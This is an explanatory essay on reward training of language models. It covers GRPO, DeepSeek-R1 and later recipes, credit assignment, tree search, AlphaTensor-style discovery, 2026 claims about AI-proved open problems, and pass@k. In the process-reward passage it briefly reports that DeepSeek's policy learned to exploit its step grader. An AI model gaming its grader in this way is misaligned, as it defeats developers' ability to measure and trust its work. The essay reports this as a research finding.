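If all eight programs fail, the mean reward and every advantage are zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward then contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight pass, but that matters less because the model can already solve the problem.

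A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a $1 - 0.99^8$, or 7.7%, chance of at least one success in eight attempts. On average, the developer has to generate about 13 groups of eight, or a little over 100 attempts, to get one group that changes the model. A group of 64 would include a success 47% of the time, but would take eight times as many attempts. 90% of groups of eight contain both a success and a failure when the model's success rate is 25%.

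A pass or fail result carries at most one bit of information on average, and only 0.08 bits when the success rate is 1%. About four fifths of that 0.08-bit average comes from the rare successes, which carry 6.6 bits each, compared with about 0.01 for a failure.

Developers therefore try to train on problems that the model sometimes solves. Cai and colleagues measure difficulty by how many attempts the model needs to solve a problem, up to a limit of 256. Problems that the model doesn't solve within that limit are the most likely to produce empty groups. In each round of training, they take ten problems that the model solves after roughly 32 attempts and ten around the limit of 256, and have a stronger model write solutions. The weaker model imitates these 20 solutions before GRPO starts, so that some of its later attempts at hard problems may succeed and be reinforced by the reward.

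### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek tried reward training without worked examples partly because reasoning traces written by people are expensive. Guo and colleagues also suspected that these traces were poor examples to copy because they often leave out reflection and checking. A published solution, for instance, rarely includes the author's false starts. The researchers created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text.

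Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes the reward as 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek's software included a program that matched final answers, another that ran code, and a format checker. Running code can be slow, so the system ran it while the model was writing other answers.

DeepSeek measured progress on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. In the January 2025 version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, the score on the 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, counting one attempt per problem. The version *Nature* published that September gives a higher final score of 77.9%.

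AlphaGo Zero started from nothing, but R1-Zero, despite its name, started from a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this material allowed the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. They also found that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up part of its reasoning style from other AI systems.

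To address this last possibility, they trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released a month before OpenAI's o1, so its original training data could not have included output from reasoning models of that kind. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version its developer had tuned to follow instructions. This is good evidence that reward training can improve reasoning without such text to copy, although a comparison with the base model would have isolated the effect better.

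Results depended heavily on the starting model. DeepSeek's early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful gains on AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Guo and colleagues conclude that reward training from a base model works only if the model is large enough. But Qwen2-Math also has only 7 billion parameters, so specialised training on mathematics can apparently make up for small size. In both cases, the model presumably has to succeed often enough to learn from its successes.

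R1-Zero was good at mathematics but mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, and DeepSeek did not release it as its main product. *What Broke & Why* (2026) summarises the four stages of training that produced the finished DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a small set of curated reasoning examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on the resulting model's best outputs, and finished with more reinforcement learning. This process made little difference on AIME, where R1 scored 79.8%. The gain was much larger on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where R1-Zero solved 17% and R1 solved 34%.

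DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model learns better from reward or from a stronger teacher. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. A Qwen model of the same size trained to imitate 800,000 examples generated with R1 scored 72.6%. Imitation worked better here, but it needed a teacher that had itself learned from reward. Guo and colleagues add that going beyond human intelligence, where no teacher would be available, may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

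### DeepSeek's recipe in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each domain, first fine-tuning it on examples and then using GRPO with that domain's prompts and rewards. The rewards depended on length as well as correctness. The finished models have three levels of reasoning effort, and each level had its own penalty for long answers during training.

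DeepSeek's previous model had a final stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. V4 replaces that stage with on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer, a teacher model gives its probabilities for every token in that answer, and the student learns to match them. This is much like DAgger, with a teacher model as the expert. The student gets feedback on every token and on its own mistakes.

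In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported no new training algorithm. The model went through fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then on-policy distillation. DeepSeek put its effort into software that generates verifiable tasks with reference solutions and rewards, builds environments where agents can practise at low cost, and filters the tasks by quality and difficulty. It credits these changes with essentially all of the model's gains. DeepSeek is judging its own work, but its claim is consistent with the fact that an optimiser can't learn from empty groups, where the reward never varies.

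According to *What Broke & Why*, the Qwen3 models went through a similar sequence, training first on long worked examples and then on rewards. So "trained by reinforcement learning" usually describes one of several training stages, with imitation before it and often after it.

### Agents and the credit-assignment problem

An agent's actions change the state of its environment. If a coding agent deletes a file in its third action, the file is still missing at its fiftieth. Each attempt in a GRPO group therefore needs its own copy of the environment, set to the same starting state. Training normally updates the model only on the tokens it generated, not on tool output.

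*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes training agents to plan trips. The agents first imitated 1,198 successful attempts by a larger language model. They then trained with rewards on 1,000 artificial tasks, with easy, medium and hard ones in the ratio 4:3:3. Each group had eight attempts, each with up to 60 tool calls and 30,000 tokens of context. When an agent finished its plan, the larger model converted the text into structured data, which programs checked against the traveller's requirements and common sense. This mostly automatic check therefore depended on a language model converting the plan correctly.

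Suppose an agent makes 60 calls, one of which looks up hotels in the wrong city, and still produces a good plan. If its advantage is +1.73, every token it wrote gets that weight, including those in the pointless hotel search. The single result doesn't show which of the many decisions mattered, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. Comparing attempts helps less here than it did for the Fibonacci programs. The shared first line cancelled out exactly there because all eight programs had it in the same context, but after a few tool calls no two attempts are alike.

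On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang describes running into this problem while building a Go program. He trained it to imitate the moves from winning games, using KataGo as the opponent. Its win rate rose to about 50% and then stopped improving. To explain why, he imagines 100 games between two equal players in which a single move was better than usual. With 150 moves per player in each game, the winners made 15,000 moves, and the training data label all of them as equally good even though only one is a useful example. Jang adds that the method can still work with millions of games, particularly if training subtracts a baseline, as GRPO does.

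He also claimed in the recording that treating each token as a separate action would make the noise in the update grow with the square of the answer's length. Jang (2026) corrected this in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*. If the only reward $R(y)$ comes at the end, it makes no difference whether one counts the answer as a single action or as $T$ separate ones, because both lead to the same update:

$$R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

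In both cases, the variance can grow quadratically with the number of tokens, $T$, because each token contributes some randomness and these contributions may be correlated across $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of tokens. An answer of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million pairs. Quadratic growth is the worst case, when the correlations reinforce one another.

Rewards for individual steps would reduce the noise. If step $k$ earned a reward $r_k$, training could weight action $t$ by $\sum_{k \ge t} r_k$, which excludes rewards earned before that action. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) calls these process rewards, in contrast to an outcome reward, which depends only on the final state. Process rewards can also credit sound steps in an attempt that fails.

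Reliable step rewards are hard to find. DeepSeek experimented with a process reward model, a network that grades intermediate steps, and decided that its benefits didn't justify the resources it required. Defining a step in general reasoning was hard, as was judging whether a step was correct. The policy also learned to exploit the grader, and retraining the grader took further resources. Programs can check some steps, but those checks may mislead too. A programmer who reorganises a large project often breaks its tests for a while, so rewarding an agent for keeping every test passing after each edit would discourage a sensible way of working.

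For now, most training relies on the final result. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, an attempt of 100,000 tokens yields 0.08 bits of information, or less than a millionth of a bit per token. Dwarkesh quotes Karpathy describing this as sucking supervision through a straw.

### Imitating one's own successes

A developer can keep the two Fibonacci programs that passed, discard the other six, and fine-tune the model on the two as if a programmer had written them. The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) did this with written reasoning in 2022. The model writes out its reasoning for many problems, and the developer trains it to imitate the attempts that reach the right answer. The cycle then repeats with the improved model.

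One could reasonably call this imitation, since it uses the ordinary imitation loss on a fixed set of texts, but the model generated those texts and a verifier selected them. Lambert regards STaR as an approximation to the policy gradient, the family of updates that includes GRPO. STaR's first update on the two passing programs points in the same direction as the plain reward update from the Fibonacci example.

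The methods differ after that first update. STaR keeps training on the saved texts while the model changes, so its data gradually go out of date, whereas GRPO soon replaces its batch with new attempts. STaR also leaves out the failures, so the updates to the programs' shared first line no longer cancel out. If a habit of the model is equally common in good and bad attempts, STaR still trains on it whenever it appears in a good one.

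When every attempt at a problem fails, STaR gives the model the correct answer, asks for reasoning that leads to it, and then trains the model on that reasoning as though no one had supplied the answer. This provides a training signal where GRPO would have none. But the model may write reasoning that reaches the correct answer without justifying it, and a check of the final answer can't detect that.

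STaR belongs with reward training when the question is whether a learner can exceed human data. A perfect imitator of the two passing programs would pass every time, while the model that wrote them passed only a quarter of the time. The ceiling argument depends on fixed demonstrators whose errors the learner reproduces. In STaR, the verifier removes many of the errors, and the demonstrators improve each round because they are earlier versions of the learner. AlphaGo Zero also trained with an imitation loss on its own improved play, so the form of the loss is little guide to how well a method can eventually perform.

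Guo and colleagues contrast R1-Zero with STaR because they trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The contrast is weaker for the finished R1, whose third training stage is fine-tuning on selected outputs from an earlier version of the model.

### Why tree search has not carried over

AlphaGo Zero largely avoids the credit-assignment problem because its search finds a better move in nearly every position, whoever wins the game. DeepSeek tried to reproduce this with a language model. It prompted the model to mark separate reasoning steps, so that Monte Carlo tree search could treat each step like a move. A value model trained beforehand guided the search towards answers. DeepSeek then trained both the language model and the value model on the answers the search found, and repeated the cycle.

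DeepSeek's search didn't produce the steady improvement that AlphaGo Zero had shown. Text has exponentially more continuations than a board game, and when DeepSeek limited how many the search could explore from each point, the model could get stuck on mediocre solutions. A value model guided each step of the search, and a good one was hard to train. Search with a fixed value model did improve the model's answers, but repeated rounds of training on the search results remained difficult. Guo and colleagues caution that their failure doesn't show the approach can't work.

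Jang explains this in more detail. A Go position has at most 361 legal moves, so a search of a thousand simulations visits the promising ones repeatedly, and the search formula depends on those visit counts. A language model that samples a whole sentence as its next move will almost never produce the same sentence twice. If 1,600 simulations produced 1,600 different sentences, AlphaGo Zero's training target would give each a probability of 1/1,600, which provides no guidance. Using single tokens as moves would bring back repeated visits, but a search might then need thousands of levels to cover one argument, and choosing a word like "the" is seldom a meaningful decision.

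Jang also points to the difficulty of estimating value. A Go game that is nearly over is easy to score, and the network can learn to judge earlier positions from later ones. It is much harder to tell whether half a solution to a mathematics problem will lead to a correct answer, and PPO had the same difficulty with its second network. Jang thinks AlphaGo's search formula might favour obvious, correct remarks that don't help to solve the problem. But he leaves open whether another form of search could work, and suggests that it may suit mathematics better than business negotiations.

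*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, describes systems that repeatedly use tree search to generate reasoning examples and then train a model on them. These systems show that the approach can work for language models, but they are weaker evidence that it competes with GRPO at the largest scale. DeepSeek's training recipe for V4.1-Flash has no tree-search stage.

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) used search only in board games, where it works, and transferred the results to language models. They trained game-playing networks similar to MuZero through self-play, then had them run 50 simulations on each selected position. From each search, they saved the preferred move, an alternative, the opponent's likely reply and what followed. A program replayed these moves to confirm they were legal, then converted the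 record into a written explanation. The researchers trained language models on these explanations and on simpler questions, such as which moves were legal.

After training on board games, with no mathematics in the training data, Qwen3-4B-Base improved its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1% to 36.6%. Its win rate in games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%. These gains are surprisingly large, though they varied in size between models. Part of the improvement in mathematics may come from learning to lay out an answer properly, which a base model has not been trained to do.

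The result is consistent with Jang's explanation, because the search still explores a small set of legal moves under exact rules. But it suggests that a language model may be able to get around the obstacle by learning something general about weighing alternatives from a domain where search is reliable, without searching over sentences.

### The three methods compared

| | Imitation of human data | AlphaGo Zero | RLVR for language models |
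|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random weights, or a pretrained model | Random weights | A pretrained model, often already fine-tuned on examples |
| Training target | The recorded next action | The search's move probabilities, and the game result for the value estimate | The model's own attempts, weighted by advantage |
| Source of tasks | Whatever people recorded | Positions from games against itself | Problems and environments that developers collect or generate |
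| Judge | None, beyond the selection of data | Tromp-Taylor scoring | An answer key, tests, a proof checker or similar |
| Feedback per step | A target for every token | A target for every move, plus the final result | Usually one score, applied to every token |

RLVR resembles AlphaGo Zero mainly in that its outputs are scored automatically. It needs to start from a model trained to imitate human data, whereas AlphaGo Zero could start with random moves.

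AlphaGo Zero's feedback is closer to that of imitation than to that of RLVR, because it has a detailed target for every move. RLVR lacks such targets, which helps explain why language models need so many attempts. This may also explain the appeal of on-policy distillation, which restores feedback for every token once a good teacher exists.

The source of tasks affects how long training can continue. A Go program's opponent improves along with it, so its games stay informative, but a fixed set of mathematics problems gets easier as the model learns. Eventually, all eight answers in most groups are correct, and those groups produce no updates. Developers then need harder problems, which is one reason DeepSeek invests in generating them.

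The largest difference between AlphaGo Zero and GRPO is where better behaviour comes from. AlphaGo Zero's search can select a move to which the network gave a low probability. GRPO's verifier only scores what the model has written, so a better answer has to appear among the model's own samples.

A long answer can partly replace a search, however. Dwarkesh suggested to Jang that language models seem to learn this by themselves, trying one approach, giving it up and going back to another. Jang agreed, though he noted that he doesn't specialise in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's behaviour is consistent with this. On 2024 competition problems, it wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning for the simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest, and Guo and colleagues report that it used the extra length to check steps, backtrack and explore alternatives. This can make the final answer better than the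 model's first idea, but a reasoning model generally has to write out its search again for every new problem, whereas AlphaGo Zero trained its network to reach the search's conclusion immediately.

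## Why trial and reward can lead beyond human data

Reward training has to find better answers among the model's own attempts. The argument that it can nevertheless take a model beyond the people it learned from has four premises:

1. The reward does not refer to what people did.
2. The learner sometimes produces something better than its usual behaviour.
3. Training makes this better behaviour more likely.
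4. The improved learner then reaches attempts it could not reach before.

If the four premises stay true as the learner improves, the cycle can repeat, and there is no reason for it to stop at human level. AlphaGo Zero satisfied all four, and Silver and Hassabis note that the quality of its games rose with each iteration, which gave the next network better games to train on. Each premise is more doubtful for language models.

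### Where the argument could fail

Even when a program computes the reward, people choose the problems, write the tests and usually supply the answers. A model that gets full marks on solved problems has therefore only matched the answer key. But the key doesn't specify a method, so any route to the correct answer earns the same reward, including one that no textbook contains, and a method that works on solved problems may also work on unsolved ones. Some verifiers don't need an answer key. The proof checker Lean can check a proof that no person could have found, although someone still has to decide that the theorem is worth proving.

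A model can improve by being rewarded for attempts that are only slightly better than usual, and familiar steps in an unfamiliar order may be enough to produce one. But a model trained on human text varies mostly in the ways that people vary, so a thousand attempts at an open conjecture may all follow the standard approach and fail at the same point, leaving nothing to reward. Where the success rate is practically zero, the model has to work up to the problem through easier ones or learn from partial credit.

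Training also reinforces lucky guesses, though their effects mostly average out over many problems. A greater worry is that reinforcing one correct method can displace another. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that when models had many attempts at each question, the questions they could no longer solve after reward training outnumbered those they could newly solve. A learner that settles on one method may become very reliable at what it could already do and then stop improving. Whether it goes further depends on how training on one problem affects performance on others. A standard formula describes the case where there is no effect.

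### The penalty for leaving the base model

Take the base model $\pi_0$ as the reference policy in GRPO's objective, leave out the clipping, and consider a single prompt. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Wu and colleagues treat GRPO, PPO and several relatives as optimising variants of this objective, though their $\beta$ is the inverse of this one. To find the optimum, define

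$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Since the KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, the objective equals $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Training can't change $Z$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximizes the objective.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the base model uses the only correct method with probability 0.05. At $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is about 7.4, which raises the probability to 0.28. At $\beta = 0.2$ the factor is about 148, which raises it to 0.89. A method that starts with probability zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

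As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum becomes the base model conditioned on success, as in the example of the programs labelled "passed". It still produces the right answers in the same relative proportions as the base model, so on this account reward training only filters out wrong answers, though very effectively.

A language model rarely gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. Its last stage gives every token some probability, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, every finite answer that the generation rules permit has some chance of appearing. But a chance of one in a billion helps little in practice. At $\beta = 0.2$, the optimum would raise it to only about one in seven million, and training may not achieve even that, because a million attempts would have just a 0.1% chance of including the answer once.

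Developers can loosen the limit by resetting the reference model, as DeepSeek did. At $\beta = 0.2$, each round could multiply a method's odds by 148, so three rounds with a new reference each time could multiply them by about 3.3 million. That would raise a method's probability from one in a million to 77%, provided the model found the method often enough to learn from it.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all of them. If a hard problem requires the model to test small cases at five different points, and the model does so 10% of the time at each, it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts. Applying the formula to that problem alone, with $\beta = 0.2$, raises this to only about 0.15%. On an easier problem that requires testing small cases only once, the model succeeds 10% of the time, which is often enough to learn from.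 The formula with the same $\beta$ raises that to 94%. If the habit of testing small cases carries over completely, the model will solve the hard problem about 74% of the time without having trained on it. Complete transfer is a generous assumption, but even partial transfer would easily exceed 0.15%.

### The value of checking each step

Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model finds each one with probability 0.3. If the verifier checks only finished solutions, the model succeeds with probability $0.3^{10}$ and needs about 169,000 full attempts on average. If a program can check every step, and the model can retry a step without starting over, each step takes about 3.3 trials on average and the whole solution about 33.

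A single checkpoint after the fifth step reduces the work from about 169,000 whole attempts to about 823 half-length attempts, or 412 for each half. Training can have a similar effect without checkpoints. If practice on other problems raises the chance of finding each step from 0.3 to 0.5, the number of whole attempts falls to 1,024. Modest improvements at each step can therefore make a long solution practical to find, which is the main reason to take the fourth premise seriously.

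The example with 33 trials assumes a checker that recognises the right step. Lean can check that a step is valid but not that it leads towards the theorem, so a proof attempt can consist of a hundred valid steps in a useless direction. Lemmas, the smaller results that a long proof depends on, are closer to the example because a model can keep each one it proves. But a person or the model has to guess which lemmas will be useful.

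### Faster ways to multiply matrices

Matrix multiplication is an unusually clear test of whether a system can exceed human work, because people have looked for better methods since the 1960s and a computer can check any proposed method exactly. The textbook method uses eight multiplications to combine two 2-by-2 grids of numbers. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, and his method can be applied twice to multiply 4-by-4 grids with 49.

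In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor turned the search for matrix multiplication methods into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the matrix product to compute. Each move subtracts a simple array, which corresponds to one multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros remain. The player loses a point for every move, so methods with fewer multiplications score higher. AlphaTensor learned to play using a neural network and tree search, much like AlphaZero. It also trained on boards that a program had made by adding up random simple arrays, so their solutions were already known.

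AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4-by-4 grids of numbers using 47 multiplications, fewer than the best human method, in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The discovery came mostly from training combined with search, though people designed the game. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer built on AlphaTensor's results, using a more conventional search to reduce its 96 multiplications for 5-by-5 grids, again modulo 2, to 95.

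The modulo-2 method does not work for ordinary numbers, where the record remained 49 multiplications. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve reduced the record to 48 for complex numbers in 2025. This result also exceeded the best recorded human work and can be checked exactly, but AlphaEvolve found it without training a model on the task. Existing Gemini models proposed changes to a program, an evaluator scored the new versions, and the system put high-scoring programs into later prompts.

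The four premises describe AlphaEvolve quite well if the "learner" is its collection of programs. Deleting that collection would leave the same Gemini models as before, no better at finding matrix methods. AlphaEvolve's results therefore came from search at run time, using models that other training had made good at programming. So a record result in a verifiable domain shows that a system can use a good check, but not that reward training produced the ability.

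How far these systems exceeded people also depends on the measure. If a 48-multiplication method is applied repeatedly to larger grids, the number of operations grows roughly as $n^{2.79}$, where $n$ is the side length. By 2024, people had proved that methods exist with a lower exponent of about 2.371, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026).

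### Competition mathematics

AlphaProof, which DeepMind presented in July 2024, applied a similar approach to proofs. A language model translated about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. Bad translations did less harm than in a benchmark, because a statement that misses the original meaning can still be good practice.

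At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and another DeepMind system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took days, while contestants had nine hours. AlphaProof outscored most contestants but not the best, and it proved nothing the organisers didn't already know. The credit is hard to divide between training and run-time search, because AlphaProof generated variants of difficult problems and trained on them during the competition.

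A year later, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points, enough for gold, without Lean or any other tool. Three former medallists graded its written proofs. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* attributes the result to advances in reinforcement learning and a lot of computing power at run time. OpenAI says it did not train the model specifically for the Olympiad.

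### Open problems in 2026

A correct solution to an open problem is new if the problem really was open. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found solutions in existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of Erdős problems, did not know about.

The first major success was much better documented. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, mathematicians from several institutions reviewed the proof and published a nine-author companion paper. The model settled a question that the best specialists had failed to settle for 80 years, though one result doesn't make it a better mathematician than they are. Epoch AI's *Announcing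 FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the proof takes 18 pages, while a later Lean version takes 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof uses.

Successes like this don't show how often a model fails. Epoch AI therefore asked Bloom to choose 68 difficult Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, and gave each of five models one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models could consult an offline collection of papers but not the internet. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that the proof checker accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the stated theorem, or its negation, from permitted axioms. GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, solved two problems, and the other models solved none.

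Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets, which raised its total to five solved problems. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 each, but solved each of two others in only one of three attempts. It made 172 attempts at the 63 problems it never solved. Reward training would have nothing to reinforce on those problems, at least at that level of effort, while the two solved once in three attempts are nearly ideal for it.

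OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to another unreleased model and, on 6 October, published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If each family corresponds to one problem, the success rate is about 9%. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of Epoch AI's 68 problems, and many of those solutions were in OpenAI's release.

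The amount of checking varied a lot. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), which also reports that a day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent panel advising OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the findings.

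One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that computers cannot efficiently improve on certain standard approximations unless P equals NP. It comes with a Lean proof. But Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the proofs in the release had yet been understood by a human. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper barely readable without AI help and its central construction completely unfamiliar. If the proof is correct, it is hard to dismiss as a copy of something in the training data.

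A Lean proof can also differ from the paper that accompanies it. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, so the result may be correct even if the paper fails to explain it.

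OpenAI's next announcement, on 26 October, included a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists checked whether the Lean statement matched the problem, but don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The result covers only the first half of the official prize problem.

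The same announcement included an algorithm that, if correct, solves 3SAT in less than exponential time. Most researchers believed this was impossible, a conjecture called the exponential time hypothesis. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 among the intended reviewers. Their verdict was still pending on 7 November, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026).

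November brought claims that are larger still and have had less time for review:

- The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he produced with Anthropic's Claude. *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* puts its Lean code at about 17.4 million lines.
- On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the claim that P and NP differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives different numerical bounds for the two, so the second is probably not just a copy of the first. Three independently written programs have checked Anthropic's proof, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no record of a full review by mathematicians.
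- OpenAI claimed on 24 November that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The iXBT report notes that the Lean version of the lower bound covers only methods without division. Kasanmascheff mentions a competing claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2, and they can't both be right.

### Training, search or human help

Epoch AI's comparison is the best evidence that training matters, because all five models had the same tools and budget. Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none. Astra succeeded in all six attempts at one of the two, so the other models' failures on that problem probably reflect a real difference in ability rather than luck. The comparison can't establish how much of the difference came from reward, because Astra may also have had better pretraining. Pachocki emphasised better next-token prediction when he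 explained OpenAI's progress in mathematics.

OpenAI said in September that its model had resolved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. This suggests the model improved rapidly during training, but nobody outside the company can measure the improvement without results on the same problems from before that month.

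Run-time search clearly helps, but it is expensive. Astra's three extra Erdős problems cost Epoch AI about ten times as much as the original run. The Navier–Stokes effort used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars' worth of computing. By contrast, OpenAI says most of the October results came from one agent answering one prompt, using about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation on average. If so, the model itself contributed more to these results. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until people can use the model and repeat the results.

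People contributed too, most visibly by choosing the problems and preparing some of the papers. Astra produced ten results in August, and an OpenAI statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* says that humans wrote up the arguments with the model's help. People's larger contribution was earlier mathematics. Scientific American reports that Astra's key step on one problem combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Abreu and colleagues studied a similar mechanism at a far lower level, in which a model combines facts that no single expert knew. Such a combination can still be a real discovery, and human mathematicians often work this way.

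Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the mathematical models started from extensive human work. The Yang–Mills proof, for example, builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans could have finished the proof by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable groundwork for the second half of the problem and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". A proof of that half would therefore be stronger evidence that a model can go well beyond earlier human work.

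## Whether reward training gives language models new abilities

OpenAI's proofs don't show how much reward training added to the models that found them. Smaller open models allow a direct comparison, because anyone can download a base model and its reward-trained version, give both the same problems and count how many each solves. Researchers who have done this disagree about what the results mean, largely because which model solves more problems depends on how many attempts each gets.

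### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$, and pass@k is the average of this chance over all the problems. To estimate it, researchers sample $n$ attempts per problem, count the number $c$ that are correct, and calculate

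$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ include a correct one. For the eight Fibonacci programs, two of which passed, this gives 25% at $k=1$ and 79% at $k=4$.

Imagine a base model and a trained model that attempt the same 100 problems, with these chances of success per attempt:

| Number of problems | Base model | Trained model |
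|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 80% |
| 30 | 5% | 0.01% |
| 10 | one in a billion | one in a billion |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 48% and the base model 4.5%. The base model overtakes it at 22 attempts, and at 256 attempts the base model scores 90% and the trained model about 61%. Of the problems the base model could already solve, training has made the model solve 60 often and 30 almost never. Training would have brought a new solution within reach if it had raised the chance of solving one of the last ten problems from one in a billion to, say, one in a hundred.

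No sharp line separates the two kinds of change. With 100,000 attempts the trained model would also reach 90%, and with several billion both models would solve nearly everything, because almost no answer has a probability of exactly zero. "Unsolvable" therefore means only that a model failed within some number of attempts, which may be small. Cai and colleagues calculate that a problem with no success in 256 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level.

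Still, the difference between a one in a billion chance of a correct answer and a one in a hundred chance matters a great deal. A billion answers of 10,000 tokens each come to ten trillion tokens, about two thirds as much text as DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model. A model that goes from needing a billion attempts to needing a hundred has gained an ability in any practical sense, even if one can describe the change as amplifying something already there.

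A high pass@256 is also useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is correct. A student with no answer key would much rather have the trained model in the example, but a mathematician with a proof checker might prefer the base model, because the checker can discard the 255 failures.

### The curves that cross

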